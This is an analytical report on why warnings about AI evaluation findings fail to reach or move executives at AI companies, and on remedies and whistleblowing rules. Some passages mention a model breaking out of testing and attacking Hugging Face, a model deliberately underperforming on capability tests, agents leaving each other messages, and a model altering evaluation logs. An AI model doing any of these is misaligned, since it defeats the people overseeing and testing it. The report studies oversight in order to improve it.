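Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time.

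Business Standard (2026), which reprinted the article under the same title, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of it, make it possible to separate the documents from the testimony:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests | Emails that the newspaper saw |
| Executives replied that testing had to move fast | The newspaper's own statement, with no source given for it |
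| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The two employees, whom the newspaper did not name |
| Staff asked about flaws in software used for daily security work | Messages that the newspaper saw |
| OpenAI ignored such concerns or acted on them too slowly | The two employees |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Pusateri acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Pusateri did not explain in this reply what executives did about the two emails.

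The employees' emails reached people with authority, whereas the news behind the June alert apparently never reached the leaders handling the later outage. If executives answered the employees, "overruled" would be more accurate than the headline's "ignored".

The reported reply addresses the downsides of slowing down but not the employees' point, which was about whether the monitoring was adequate. Executives may have discussed that in a meeting or in messages the newspaper did not see. If they didn't, they rejected the warning without judging whether it was true.

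The two employees had apparently identified a real weakness, since OpenAI later concluded that its newer monitoring would have triggered an alert before the breach. But they did not predict an attack on another company, and better monitoring might not have prevented one.

The same article describes two exchanges with outside security researchers that resemble the partner and opponent experiments. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, complained in a shared Slack channel about how far they had gone to demonstrate it. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

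In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported another flaw through OpenAI's official programme, where the report stalled. Wardle then contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded promptly and got the report to the right engineers. Knowing Wardle may have made them quicker to act, but the official programme may also have been receiving too many reports to deal with this one quickly.

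OpenAI does act on some warnings. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. The Hugging Face breach had already shown what could go wrong, so executives had more reason to believe such concerns and would have looked much worse for dismissing them.

### Earlier warnings about security

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from November, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

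The concerns were about spies and thieves, not dangerous capability findings. For example, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, added that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

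Five sources are stronger evidence than one, but outsiders can't tell whether they saw the same events or whether any of them also spoke to The New York Times. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, was willing to be named and wrote on X that leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The post supports the view that competition makes executives resist warnings, though it is one person's opinion of their motives.

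One person told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. If so, the company made this large change about four years after the first warnings and soon after a public failure.

Keeping the shared repository might have been defensible in 2022, when its size and complexity made it hard for an intruder to search. AI agents can now search that much code. An executive who rejects a warning for a good reason can therefore turn out to be wrong later if nobody checks whether the reason still holds.

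### How deafness produces silence

People who see managers ignore warnings come to expect the same treatment, which feeds a climate of silence.

Evaluators who see managers ignore warnings could quickly lose confidence that the next one will be acted on. Suppose an evaluator has seen *n* warnings, of which managers acted on *a*, and estimates the chance that they will act on the next one as (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate starts at 50%, then falls to 20% after three ignored warnings and about 14% after five. An evaluator who thinks reporting is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 16% would now keep quiet. If managers then acted on a colleague's warning, the estimate would rise to 25%, and the evaluator would speak up again.

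One dramatic case may influence people more than several dull ones. For example, hearing that a colleague lost work after writing critical reports may be enough to deter an auditor from writing them.

When some staff stop reporting concerns, managers can also become less receptive to the warnings they still receive. If moderate people stop first, the remaining warnings come from the most determined critics, whom managers may regard as opponents. A manager could then sincerely say that only the usual complainers are worried, without realising that everyone else has given up on reporting.

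The OpenAI reports don't show that this happened. Employees said that staff continued to raise concerns about testing for months, and the complaints to Reuters cover several years, so some people evidently kept trying after others had failed. But journalists are less likely to hear from someone who gave up after one failed warning.

### When refusing a warning is reasonable

Executives can't act on every warning. In a company with hundreds of safety and security staff, somebody will nearly always have an honest reason to delay a release. If each of 60 warnings a year stopped a project for a week, the company would never release anything. Staff can also be wrong about the danger, or unaware of a safeguard that another team has already built.

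The experiments on deafness don't measure how well managers tell true warnings from false ones. Participants typically read that a project is in serious trouble, and the researchers treat continuing as the mistake. If one manager acts on 90% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, and another acts on 70% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, an experiment with only true warnings would make the first look better, although the second is much better at telling them apart. A fairer experiment would include false warnings too.

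It would also help to separate good reasons for doubting a messenger, such as a record of false alarms, from bad ones, such as the messenger's gender. It is harder to say whether seeing the messenger as an opponent is a good reason, because someone who dislikes a project may exaggerate its faults or may be the only person willing to look for them.

Dangerous capability findings call for more caution than most business warnings because people outside the company would suffer much of the harm. An executive who counts only the company's losses will reject too many warnings. Executives can also take smaller steps than stopping everything. Those who received the two emails could have asked someone to spend a few days checking which tests lacked monitoring, and they may have done so.

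### What a record would show

The outcome alone doesn't show whether an executive had good reasons for not acting on a warning, because executives often get lucky after careless decisions and are sometimes wrong even when they are careful. A record written at the time is better evidence if it shows how the executive reached the decision.

The record should include the warning in the messenger's own words, the name of the person who decided, and the evidence that person looked at. The reason for refusing should address the warning itself. For example, "We checked the eight planned tests, and the security team can see the agents' network activity in all of them" addresses a warning about monitoring. "We need to launch on time" explains why the executive doesn't want to act, but doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

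An executive may accept that a warning is correct and still decide to run the risk. The record should then include how large the executive thinks the risk is, why the benefit justifies it, and what would change the decision, such as a second unexplained connection to the internet. It should also include a date for reviewing the decision, so that a refusal to act in 2022 does not remain in force in 2026 simply because everyone has forgotten it.

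When a manager decides not to act on a warning and doesn't explain why, the employee who gave it can't tell whether anyone read it. Sending the employee the reasons, as well as recording them, would show that the warning was considered. If the employee learns that another team is already monitoring the tests, they can point out what that team missed or stop worrying.

OpenAI documents the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, so a finding that goes through that panel should leave a written record. A warning emailed to an executive may leave only a short reply. If OpenAI has notes showing that executives examined the monitoring before they replied, those notes would be strong evidence against the charge that it ignored the two employees.

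Records of why an executive refused a warning can be unreliable, because an executive can write a polished justification for a decision made in thirty seconds, and one who fears a lawsuit may prefer to write nothing. Looking at many refusals together therefore helps. If one warning in five is sound, there is about an 11% chance that ten in a row are all unsound (0.8¹⁰), so ten refusals prove little. For thirty in a row the chance is about 0.1%, so an executive who has refused all thirty has almost certainly rejected at least one sound warning.

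## Remedies tested in software projects

Organisations have tried many ways of getting bad news about software projects to someone who can act on it. They have brought in auditors, put senior executives in charge, opened anonymous channels, let staff bet on delivery dates and trained managers to take criticism better. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Many experiments asked only what people would do in a hypothetical situation, and the evidence for some popular practices comes mostly from the people who use them.

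A remedy also has to fit the stage at which people stop passing the finding on. An anonymous hotline may help an evaluator who is afraid to report, but it doesn't help when an executive has already heard the warning and hasn't acted on it.

### Independent audits

Audits are meant to make problems harder to hide. In the earlier example, an evaluator would lose 8 by admitting to hurried elicitation and 40 if a manager discovered it, but the chance of discovery was only 5%. If an audit raises that chance to 25%, the evaluator would lose 10 on average by hiding it, so admitting it becomes the better choice.

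Keil and colleagues found that audits can discourage staff from sharing information. On the nine state government projects they studied, staff who thought the oversight board's questions were unfair or useless told the auditors as little as they could. The auditors interpreted the missing information as deception or incompetence and asked more questions, which confirmed the staff's opinion of the questioning. The researchers called this a "self-reinforcing cycle of distrust". They saw the full cycle in five projects and parts of it in others.

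The trouble on the large public safety project began with an earlier system, which a former chief information officer of the same agency had built without the board's approval. The board found out just before the launch and questioned the officer's successor in public. Staff believed the board had treated their agency more harshly ever since. At one meeting, an auditor asked a project manager whether there was a schedule for which counties would get the new system next. The team had worked out the order but not the dates, and the manager simply said no. Soon the head of the agency was complaining that the project had no schedule.

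Agencies and auditors kept secrets from each other. One interviewee described projects that kept two sets of books, and others said that agencies split up projects to stay below the $500,000 threshold for the board's review. The auditors hid their list of more than 100 checks from the agencies because they feared that staff would write their reports to pass the checks. When two auditors rated their confidence in the reports from 33 projects, their most common rating was 70%, and they rated none above 90%.

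An audit can backfire if auditors humiliate people who admit to problems. In the evaluator's case, the penalty for admitting a problem might rise from 8 to 15. That exceeds the average penalty of 10 for hiding it, so the evaluator goes back to hiding it, even though the audit has made discovery five times as likely.

The study doesn't show that audits increased misreporting overall, because the board oversaw all nine projects and the researchers had no unaudited ones for comparison. Keil and colleagues propose that heavy auditing leads to more misreporting, but they leave this for others to test, and some details of their cases are evidence against it. Managers on one project passed off unfinished work as complete although the auditors were paying them little attention. On another, the threat of an outside audit improved the reports, and the auditors later reduced their scrutiny. The board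 also questioned people at public meetings, which few companies do.

Their suggested remedies are also untested. Auditors and project staff could explain their methods to each other, meet to discuss what has gone well, or swap jobs for a while. One chief information officer got on better with the board by phoning its toughest questioner before each meeting. But an auditor who becomes too friendly with the staff may stop looking for problems.

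Audits work best against softened reports. An auditor who repeats a test may also discover a danger that nobody had recognised. Because the state board controlled managers' funding, it could even act against those who ignored it. An auditor who can only write a report lacks that power over an executive.

An auditor of a dangerous capability evaluation needs the raw results. On one of the government projects, staff believed that the auditors checked only whether each release arrived on time, not what was in it. Similarly, an auditor who reads a summary of an evaluation could confirm that the team ran every planned test without learning that the model's tools were broken for half of them. The auditor needs the transcripts, the number of attempts, the hours spent on elicitation, and enough access to the model to repeat a few tests. The logs must also be protected from alteration by the model.

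### A senior sponsor

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a 2014 article for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, warned that having a senior executive sponsor a project can make reporting worse. The four researchers who studied the state projects wrote it, drawing on 14 studies. A senior sponsor should still help with the deaf effect, since the person who hears the bad news has the power to act on it.

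In *Yes Men*, a short summary of that article, Keil explains that staff don't want to look bad in front of powerful people. Participants in the research were less willing to report truthfully on a project that was the "brainchild of someone in senior management who has repeatedly championed the project". This fits the survey finding that an executive's power affected how much project managers slanted their reports. Keil's finding doesn't show that projects with senior sponsors fail more often, and such a sponsor may also win a project money and attention it would otherwise lack.

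A senior executive may not act on bad news either. *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects* (Keil, 2019) describes how California's Department of Motor Vehicles tried to replace an old database at an estimated cost of $29 million. Employees told the department's director, Frank Zolin, that they doubted the project would work, and the head of the data centre called it "a turkey". Zolin carried on because the department had already committed $35 million or $40 million. He later admitted that he had probably wasted another $6 million to $12 million trying to save that investment.

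Keil recommends announcing in advance the point at which a project will lose its funding, and having someone with no stake in continuing the project evaluate it. Capability thresholds already apply the first idea to AI models. To apply the second, evaluators would report to a senior person who has not championed the model or promised a launch date. That person would need enough authority to delay the launch. Keil also suggests a project management office whose head mentors project managers. An evaluation team could have a similar mentor, but this advice is untested.

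### Anonymous reporting

Anonymous channels are for people who have recognised a problem and are afraid to report it. Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2013) ran an online experiment on such channels in *The Drivers in the Use of Online Whistle-Blowing Reporting Systems*. Working professionals read about someone misusing a company's computers and said whether they would report it through a reporting website. Trust in the system, perceived risk and anonymity all affected their stated willingness to report, but leaving out the reporter's name had less effect than other aspects of anonymity.

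*Towards A Cross-Cultural Model Of Online Whistle-Blowing Systems Use* (Lowry, Rouibah and colleagues, 2012) describes a plan for a related experiment that gives an idea of those aspects. The planned scenarios varied whether the system identified the reporter, how close the people involved were, what others knew, whether several people shared the responsibility, and how serious the misconduct was, from playing a computer game during a meeting to hacking into a system. Six features with two forms each made 64 versions of the story.

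The type of channel also affects how safe people feel. In Young (2015), *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, participants thought online systems protected their anonymity significantly better than telephone hotlines or open-door policies. They could be wrong about a particular system, since an ordinary company website may record who logged in. Young proposed protecting anonymity by encrypting messages, removing identifying data from files and using Tor, a network that conceals where a message came from.

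Many people have suspected that investigators take anonymous reports less seriously, which would make those reports less useful. One experiment that seemed to support this no longer counts as evidence, because a journal retracted it after a university investigation found misconduct in two of the author's papers (Retraction Watch, *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction*, 2015).

Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*. They asked investigators to judge simulated reports of wrongdoing. The investigators found anonymous reporters less credible than named ones when reporters could only send a message, but the difference was no longer significant when the two could write back and forth. In that case, the investigators also set aside similar amounts to look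 into both kinds of report. A small difference may remain, but it makes sense that conversation helps, because an anonymous person can prove their knowledge by answering questions.

Those answers can also reveal who the person is. Suppose three people ran a test and one of them reports anonymously that the elicitation was poor. A manager who guesses at random has a one-in-three chance of being right. If one of the three complained about the same thing at last week's meeting, the manager can probably tell who made the report. The manager may also blame the wrong person, so the report can harm a colleague who didn't make it.

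The simple rule for reporting can show when anonymity is worth having. In the earlier example, a report had an expected benefit of 5 and cost the evaluator 8, so the evaluator stayed silent. Anonymity reduces the expected cost to 8 times the chance of exposure, but it may also make the report less persuasive:

| Type of report | Expected benefit | Chance of exposure | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
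| Named | 5 | 100% | 8 | Silent |
| Anonymous, from a team of three | 5 | 33% | 2.7 | Reports |
| The same, but half as persuasive | 2.5 | 33% | 2.7 | Silent |
| Anonymous, but the evaluator has already complained openly | 5 | 90% | 7.2 | Silent |

Anonymity would help in only one of these invented cases. It would do very little for the evaluator who had already raised the problem openly.

Anonymity also does not make anyone feel responsible. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* describes a laboratory experiment in which close to 60% of participants who knew about a problem reported it when the outcome depended on them alone. The share fell to 20% when a second person could also report it and reporting brought no personal gain. A second witness made no such difference when reporting was in people's own interest. A company could respond by naming one person for each evaluation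 who must report anything worrying, which is nearly the opposite of an anonymous system.

Another possible remedy is a formal reporting channel outside the normal hierarchy, which Maseko, Zhou and Tsokota (2020) recommended but did not test in *A framework to manage reluctance to bad news reporting on software projects*. They interviewed ten people who worked on software projects at three Zimbabwean universities and held a discussion with five users. Participants complained that they got no reply when they reported problems, which made them reluctant to try again. One was more confident about reporting because the university had an open-door policy and clear work plans. Staff may therefore welcome an open-door policy even if it offers no anonymity.

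Most of the experiments on anonymous channels concern misconduct, in which the reporter accuses somebody. An evaluator who reports that a model is good at designing weapons need not accuse anyone, so making such reports routine may work better than an anonymous channel. Anonymity would be more useful for an accusation, such as a claim that a manager told the team to omit a bad result. The company could make it harder to guess who sent a report by letting staff outside the team read the transcripts, but it has the most reason to restrict the most dangerous ones.

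### Correcting biased reports

If executives know how often managers soften their reports, they can adjust for it. They don't have to persuade anyone to be more honest, so this remedy could work even in a company where people are afraid.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a project in trouble arrives on an executive's desk as red 42% of the time, amber 33% and green 25%. Suppose too that a sound project arrives as red 2% of the time, amber 8% and green 90%. If 300 of 1,000 projects are in trouble, the executive sees:

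| Report | In trouble | Sound | Chance of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 126 | 14 | 90% |
| Amber | 99 | 56 | 64% |
| Green | 75 | 630 | 11% |

An executive who had taken amber to mean a minor difficulty would learn from the correction that an amber project is more likely than not to be in serious trouble. But the correction can't show which 75 of the 705 green projects are failing, or recover facts that managers left out of their reports.

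A company could use a statistical model like Kaufmann's to identify unusually optimistic reports, but overwriting them would be risky. In Kaufmann's data, more optimistic reports were associated with better results, so moving them towards the average could have made them less accurate.

Governments already correct cost forecasts in a similar way. Since 2003, British Treasury guidance has told departments to add a margin for optimism when they appraise a project. For equipment and software development, the margin on capital costs can start as high as 200%, and departments may reduce it by showing that they have dealt with particular risks. The policy is widely used, but it is not a controlled test of whether decisions improve. It also gives planners a reason to adjust their figures in advance to offset the margin.

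To correct its capability scores, a company would need to know how far off its earlier scores were. It could have experts spend several extra weeks on each model after the normal tests. Suppose the experts raised the scores of ten past models by an average of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4. If a new model scores 66 against a threshold of 70, the company's best estimate of its true score is 72. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 69% chance that the model is over the threshold.

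Ten models are a small sample, however, and the next may differ from all of them. If the experts examine only models that already looked suspicious, the average will be misleading. The method also assumes that extra effort brings out a model's full ability, which may be false if the model deliberately underperforms.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when a project finishes on time and sells for 10 cents, the price implies roughly a 10% chance that it will. A programmer who knows that the work is far behind can profit by betting on a delay, without telling a manager. A market can therefore reveal information that people would otherwise keep to themselves, and it does so through a price rather than a written summary that someone could soften.

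Gerhard Ortner ran one of the first prediction markets inside a company, at Siemens Austria in the late 1990s. Employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The company's usual planning tools indicated that it could, but the market price implied that a delay was very likely. The project finished late. This result comes from only one company, though, and software projects miss their deadlines so often that someone who always predicted delays would also have been right.

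Todd Proebsting reported a similar result at Microsoft a few years later. About two dozen people connected with an internal testing tool could bet on when it would be ready. The official date was about three months away, but the price of bets that the tool would be on time collapsed almost as soon as trading opened. The manager responsible then asked the team what was wrong. The tool came out roughly three months late. The market price gave early warning of the delay because the people building the tool already expected it but had not told their manager, or at least had not made the manager understand.

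Prediction markets at other companies have mostly forecast sales and other business results. At Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott had small groups of employees trade on future printer sales, and the markets usually came closer than the official forecasts. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets improved on expert forecasts at all three, cutting the average squared error by as much as 25%. Prices at Google were too optimistic, however, so a market can remove employees' fear of telling the boss and still reflect what they hope will happen.

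Whether markets do better than other ways of collecting opinions is less clear. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found in a field experiment that a market predicted the answers to long-term questions about as well as the Delphi method. In Delphi, people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each. In a laboratory task, markets did about as well as Delphi, structured group discussions and ordinary meetings, but participants found markets harder to use and discounted their results more often. Executives may therefore be especially likely to ignore a market's warning, an instance of the deaf effect, because a price is easier to dismiss than a colleague's argument.

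Company markets also have few traders. *Corporate prediction markets* describes liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with, as crucial to a market's accuracy. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, can solve this problem, but the company may lose money on it. In a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, the company chooses a number *b* that determines how much money it takes to move the price. Moving the market's estimate of an event's chance from 50% to 90% means buying *b* × ln 9 contracts for a total of *b* × ln 5. With *b* at 100, that is about 220 contracts for $161, and each contract pays $1 if the event happens. The trader gains $59 if it happens and loses the $161 if it doesn't. The company can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69.

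The program lets even three evaluators trade, but it can't make up for having so few opinions. One overconfident person can move the price a long way if *b* is low, while someone with good information needs a lot of money to do so if *b* is high. With only three traders, it may also be obvious who bet on a bad result.

Another difficulty is finding a question that events will settle. Collins explains in *Prediction markets* that each contract concerns a specific event and expires on a specific date. A delivery date suits this format, but "Is this model dangerous?" does not. Traders could bet on whether the company will declare that the model has crossed a threshold, but they would be predicting the company's decision. If they expected executives to explain away a bad result, they would bet against a declaration even while believing the model was dangerous. A market on whether criminals will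 misuse the model has another flaw, because a high price might persuade the company to cancel the release, and then nobody would learn whether the forecast was right.

A better question for the market would be whether an outside team, given four weeks, will get this model to score above 70 on this test. That question has a definite answer, and the evaluators may know a lot about it. If their own test produced a score of 55 but market prices implied a 60% chance that the outside team would pass 70, an executive would have good reason to ask about the elicitation. The company would have to commit to the outside test in advance and keep the traders from influencing it. Given those requirements, it might do just as well to ask each evaluator privately for a probability, which takes less effort and works even with three people.

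### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. The exercise helps people recognise problems, and it makes them less likely to keep quiet, because the leader has asked them to name flaws.

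Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Many later writers have repeated this figure. But the researchers measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, without checking whether they were correct. The effect also seemed to come from treating the event as certain, whether people imagined it in the past or the future.

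In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared premortems with other ways of criticising a plan. They gave 178 people a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some carried out a premortem, some listed the plan's strengths and weaknesses, and others listed only its weaknesses. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. That is helpful if they were overconfident, but a method that lowered confidence in good and bad plans alike would produce the same result. A stronger experiment would use plans whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and test whether premortems lowered confidence more in the plans that had failed.

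For a capability evaluation, the team should imagine that its tests missed something the model could do. The leader could say, "A year from now, someone has used this model for an attack that we said it could not carry out. What did we miss?" One evaluator might write that the team gave the model only two hours for each task, and another that nobody tested it together with other agents. The team should do this before the tests begin, while there is time to improve them and nobody has a result to defend.

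A premortem takes perhaps an hour and works with a team of three, which makes it easier to adopt than a prediction market. But it can fail if the leader thanks everyone and changes nothing. Each serious concern needs someone to look into it and record what they find.

### Blameless reviews

In a blameless review of an incident, the reviewers assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google set out its own version in a 2016 book on running reliable software. An engineer who caused an outage can explain in detail what they did and why it seemed right, without expecting punishment. The reviewers look for changes to the system that would prevent the same mistake.

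The reasoning behind blameless reviews fits Park and colleagues' finding that people report a defect more readily when it isn't their fault. But their experiment shifted blame to an outside vendor, and removing blame altogether, as a blameless review tries to do, may have a different effect.

The evidence that reviews help is stronger than the evidence that making them blameless helps. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, and found that debriefing after a task improved performance by about 25% on average. Much of this research involved military, medical or laboratory teams, and it measured how well people did the task, not how readily they reported bad news. To test the effect of blamelessness, a company could randomly assign comparable incidents to a blameless review or an ordinary one and count how many problems staff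 volunteered over the following months.

A review of a missed finding can help people recognise the next one and make them less afraid to report it, but it comes too late to catch the first. After the June port sweep, for example, reviewers could have asked OpenAI's responders why they saw no need to stop the test.

A review needs a trigger, however. Google's book lists triggers such as an outage that users notice or a loss of data. A missed dangerous capability may cause neither for months. An AI company would need other triggers, such as a later test that finds a capability an earlier test ruled out, or a model that does something its restrictions should have prevented. Whoever gave the earlier all-clear would then know beforehand that a review would follow and what it would be like.

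A promise to be "blameless" also needs limits. A company has good reason to discipline a manager who deliberately removed a warning from a report. The promise will reassure staff only if they know, before an incident happens, where honest error ends. It would be hard to believe in a company that had recently dismissed people for reasons their colleagues didn't understand.

### Training in psychological safety

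Training can teach managers to ask for criticism, respond calmly to bad news and admit their own mistakes. It can also let staff practise raising concerns. If this works, staff should be more willing to report concerns, and managers may be less likely to ignore them.

Software companies often justify training in psychological safety by pointing to Project Aristotle, in which Google studied about 180 of its own teams and concluded in 2015 that psychological safety was the most important feature of effective ones. But Google only observed existing teams. Success may make people feel safe, or a good manager may produce both, so the project doesn't show that training would improve a team.

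Healthcare has more direct evidence. In 2020 Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up among healthcare staff. The attempts used methods such as workshops, videos and simulated emergencies, and had mixed results. Many of the studies asked staff how they felt after the training, which is much easier to change than whether they speak up when a senior doctor is about to make a mistake.

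Changing managers' habits may work better than a course. Silvia Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe ran a randomised trial with more than a thousand teams at a global healthcare company. They reported that psychological safety rose when managers used one-to-one meetings to pay more attention to each employee as an individual. The trial is stronger evidence than a survey of existing teams, but it again measured what employees said about their team, not whether bad news reached anyone.

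An evaluation team could easily adopt the same habit by having its lead ask each evaluator privately, once a week, "What result are you least sure about?" This would make it normal to have doubts and give evaluators an occasion to mention them. It would do little for an evaluator who trusts the lead but expects executives to ignore the concern.

To test whether the training affects reporting, a company could plant worrying results, as described earlier, and compare trained teams with untrained ones. Suppose untrained teams report 60% of the planted results and trained teams report 80%. The company would need about 80 planted results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. Few companies have that many evaluation teams, so most would have to either test the same teams repeatedly, which might make them suspicious, or pool results with other companies.

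## Reporting channels and legal duties at AI companies

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave staff some way to report concerns outside their own team, and California required the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous channel. Nearly all of these channels depend on someone deciding to report. They may help an evaluator who is afraid of a manager, but not one who mistakes a dangerous result for a software fault and so sees nothing to report.

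### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. One of OpenAI's examples is "emerging risk from new model capabilities", so an evaluator can raise a finding even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees.

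OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. Compliance can ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions without learning who they are, which should make their reports more credible.

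Compliance reviews each safety concern with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or it may pass the concern up to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The board therefore sees a concern only if somebody decides to send it. This channel lets an evaluator bypass a team lead who softens findings, but a reviewer in Compliance could soften them too.

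OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns and describes their review as less than a formal investigation. An evaluator who raises a concern five days before a launch can't tell from OpenAI's policy whether anyone will review it in time.

OpenAI expects managers to pass issues up promptly, so a team lead who holds back a finding is breaking the policy, unless they honestly think the finding is unimportant.

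Staff may also report to outside authorities, such as regulators or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. METR is a private organisation, not an authority, and OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. After the dismissals in October 2026, an evaluator would be wise to get written permission before discussing a finding with METR.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had reviewed the previous version and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it found no way for people who report concerns to appeal, and no commitment to tell staff or the public how many reports arrive and what happens to them.

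AIWI also cited research by Kohn and others, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using an official channel therefore doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. The figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people probably try their employer first.

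### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, an open forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's anonymous channel has firmer rules than OpenAI's. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

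But this channel covers only breaches of the policy. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic skipped a promised test can use it, whereas one who finds that a model is alarmingly good at biology would have to tell a manager or post in the open forum, because that finding is not a breach. AIWI noted that Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies.

Anthropic's Risk Reports may do more to prevent findings from being softened. Anthropic promises to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. An evaluator can therefore check whether the report includes a worrying result. Critical comments from internal reviewers go to the chief executive along with the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors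 pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The reports have two weaknesses. They appear only every three to six months, and with 200 readers, each may leave it to someone else to object. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the 30 days start only once someone has made that determination.

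In August 2026 Anthropic also gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it review the company's risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a reviewer could find an engineer's message raising a concern that was missing from the report, without anyone having to forward it. The idea is promising, but AI analysts can understate problems too, and this one was reviewing a report on the risks of models like itself.

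Google DeepMind has published the least about its whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's staff as covered by the code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and only fragments of the policy as public. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind had still not published its policy. An outsider therefore can't tell who would receive a report about a dangerous model or whether the board would see it.

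The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an overall score of 4.9, slightly above OpenAI's 4.8 and Anthropic's 4.7. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protects and 2 for how easily they can find the policy. OpenAI has since rewritten its policy, so its scores are out of date. None of the three companies appears to publish figures on how often staff use its reporting channels.

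### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A dangerous capability evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer on another team who notices agents leaving each other messages may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

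The danger must also be very large, involving more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. But an evaluator with a puzzling result may not know whether it points to a catastrophe or a bug, and the law gives the least protection at that early stage. The law separately protects reports that a company has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow its published safety framework.

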